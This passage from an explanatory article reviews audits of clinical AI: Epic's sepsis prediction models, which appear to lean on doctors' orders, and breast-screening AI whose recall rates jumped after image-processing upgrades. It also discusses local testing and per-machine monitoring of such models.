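In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Most tests included predictions made right up until the patient met those criteria, so they would have counted as successes many warnings that gave doctors no new information.

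Part of the fall to 0.47 comes from making the task harder. An earlier cut-off leaves less information in the record and gives a patient with sepsis fewer chances to receive a high score. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. As a rough estimate, the orders account for the 0.06 difference.

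The model almost certainly relied to some extent on doctors' decisions, since antibiotics were among its inputs. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suggested in a news release that some of the model's data might unintentionally reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the model in different workflows and reported benefits to patients. Wiens and Epic could both be right, because an alarm that arrives after a doctor first suspects sepsis might still speed up treatment.

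Of the audits in this section, this one came closest to identifying a cue that a user could name. Any doctor could have written "ignore orders for antibiotics, fluids, cultures and lactate", but a hospital could more easily delete those orders from the input. The comparison model suggests that little useful evidence would remain, since without the orders it did no better than guessing before treatment. Suppressing the cue would have revealed that the model gave no early warning. Providing one would still have required a more capable model that could find better evidence in the same records, if such evidence was there.

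*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found similar problems in two county emergency departments, where the model caught 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different algorithm, and its label is Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition of sepsis. It is also trained further on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it across 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems.

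| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the criteria for sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians' orders | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alarms that were correct at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version, running in the background on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The revised model was better everywhere, and its AUC hardly fell when the researchers moved the cut-off to the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. That is good evidence that it depends much less on doctors' orders. It may still use them, because *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) lists medications and procedures among its inputs. All four health systems had trained the model on local records, so the comparison cannot separate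 the effect of the new label from the effect of local training.

The new label, Sepsis-3 as the researchers applied it, counts a patient as a case only if doctors ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If everyone missed a patient's sepsis, the patient would count as healthy and any alarm for that patient would count as false. Alarms may also have prompted some of the orders that later confirmed them, but the rate of sepsis did not change after the new model arrived, which suggests that this effect was not large.

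The definition may also place the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed cases based on eight real patients. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. The revised model's median warning came 10.3 hours before onset in Oregon, but 4.2 hours before at MetroHealth and 1.9 at Emory. The comparison is loose, because clinicians reading a written case may act sooner than they would on a busy ward. If it holds, the remedy is again to train on a different label or, for a promptable model, to ask a different question.

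As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations used the revised model and more than 100 still used the original, seven years after its release and four years after the first critical audit.

### A software upgrade that radiologists could hardly see

In breast screening, a radiologist or an AI system "recalls" a woman for further tests if her mammogram looks suspicious. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which an AI system began recalling far more women after an upgrade to the X-ray machines' image-processing software. The upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way the human eye could hardly detect.

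The evaluation ran a commercial system on stored mammograms from 55,916 women in a Scottish screening service. The system would have recalled between 8 and 13 per cent of women each month before the mammography machines were upgraded, and between 24 and 39 per cent afterwards. The first human reader's recall rate hardly changed. Four machines received the upgrade at different times, and the jump followed the upgrade on each of them, so a change in the patients is very unlikely to explain it. The researchers found the cause by reading the technical information stored with each image.

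They had identified the event responsible, but not the image feature the AI was responding to. By the definitions used here, the system's answers relied on the processing, but the processing need not have been a shortcut, because there is no sign that software version predicted cancer in the training data. The system still ranked cancers well above healthy mammograms, with an AUC of 0.95 over the whole period, but its scores had drifted upwards relative to a fixed threshold.

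An instruction to ignore sharpness would have been a poor remedy. Nobody knew about the problem until the recall rate jumped, and the model would have had to discount a change that radiologists could barely see. Sharpness also affects how clearly small signs of cancer show up. Setting just two thresholds, one for each software version, brought the overall recall rate down to 13 per cent, still well above the human rate of about 5 per cent.

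*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with Google's system. On stored images from five UK screening services, the system recalled 10.9 per cent of women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3 per cent of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer. The team then ran it at 12 London sites in 2023 without letting it affect anyone's care. It recalled 11.3 and 12.3 per cent of women at the two services involved, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 per cent for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent.

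The original threshold came from images taken around 2016. Kelly and colleagues attribute the excess to a shift between those images and the 2023 images, which affected human readers too. They do not isolate a single feature, and the newer machines may be only part of the explanation. As in Scotland, the model still ranked patients accurately, and the remedy was a new threshold.

Such shifts are likely to recur. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 mammography machines across the United Kingdom between January 2023 and February 2024. The machines were of seven models, each running between two and seven software versions. One model had ten image-processing settings. The X-ray dose on one manufacturer's machines ranged from 80 to 150 per cent of the standard, and at least one screening unit used image processing that no other unit did. Nobody tested how an AI system responded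 to each combination, so this is only evidence that errors could occur.

### Audits that find no cue

Some audits show only that a system performed badly. Consultant radiologists at a breast screening unit in Derby found that AI software recalled more women and missed significantly more cancers than human readers did, according to AuntMinnieEurope. That is reason enough not to rely on the software, but the article doesn't identify a cause that an instruction could address.

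Other audits find faults outside the model, which no test of the model itself could reveal. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that an old coding error logged staff out after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the images of 4,992 women, 29 per cent of the total, never reached the AI.

Deployment can also go well. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covers 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The result is encouraging, although the radiologists chose when to use the system, which may have affected the comparison. The study also measured how well radiologists and software worked together, so a shortcut in the software could go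 undetected if radiologists overruled the bad suggestions it caused.

The main audits also differ in how early they could have helped:

| Audit | The model's time in use when the data came in | Published | Cue or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Epic model, initial evaluation | Roughly its first two years | 2021 | Shortfall, traced to the label |
| First Epic model, Kamran and colleagues | Roughly its first three years | 2024 | A likely cue, doctors' orders |
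| Revised Epic model, Wong and colleagues | The first 2 to 17 months at each health system | 2026 | Many false alarms, no cue |
| Scottish breast screening | Not in use, stored images only | 2023 | A software upgrade |
| London breast screening, Kelly and colleagues | About six weeks, with no effect on care | 2026 | A shift towards newer images |

### Testing locally before use

Each hospital should test a model on its own patients before relying on it. With the revised sepsis model, a threshold of 37 caught 60 per cent of cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch as many. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients, even with the same software and a good AUC. The London trial showed that a silent run can expose a serious problem in two weeks, before it affects any patients.

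A quick local test can measure recall rates but not all missed cancers, because many come to light only when a woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening three years later. Kelly and colleagues followed the women in their stored data for 39 months to count these cancers, but could use only about three months of outcomes for the silent run. If a hospital insisted on the longer test, its supplier would probably have replaced the software by the end, and the results would not describe the new version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of one mammography system. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, an improvement on the older version's 87.1 per cent.

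Rare groups are a harder problem because they provide too few cases to measure a model's performance precisely. The London run included 9,266 women and only 73 cancers. Suppose a hospital sees 200 patients with a pneumothorax in a year, and 40 of them have no drain. If a model catches 30 of the 40, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 62 to 88 per cent, which is too wide to distinguish a tolerable model from a dangerous one. Groups defined by equipment can be even smaller. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) describes a dataset in which one software version accounts for 136 of about 40,000 mammography examinations. At a typical screening rate of eight cancers per 1,000 women, 136 examinations would include about one cancer.

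Larger trials can help with this. A British trial due to start in autumn 2025 is planned to include 660,000 women and several AI systems, according to the University of Glasgow. But a trial of that size takes years, and it cannot test the effects of software upgrades that hospitals make afterward.

These objections apply mainly to tests that depend on suitable patients arriving. A paired test of an instruction can use existing films, so a hospital could measure the cue effect the same day. Because known cues can be tested this quickly, ordinary local testing is most valuable for unknown ones.

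For those, hospitals can at least track a model's outputs separately for each machine and software version, even without a theory about what the model is using. In Scotland, such a record would have shown the jump in recalls within weeks. Smaller changes are much harder to see, because Kelly and colleagues found that recall rates varied substantially from week to week. A site like those in London, which screened roughly 130 women a week, would recall about 8 women at a rate of 6 per cent and about 10 at 8 per cent, and chance alone often produces a difference of two.
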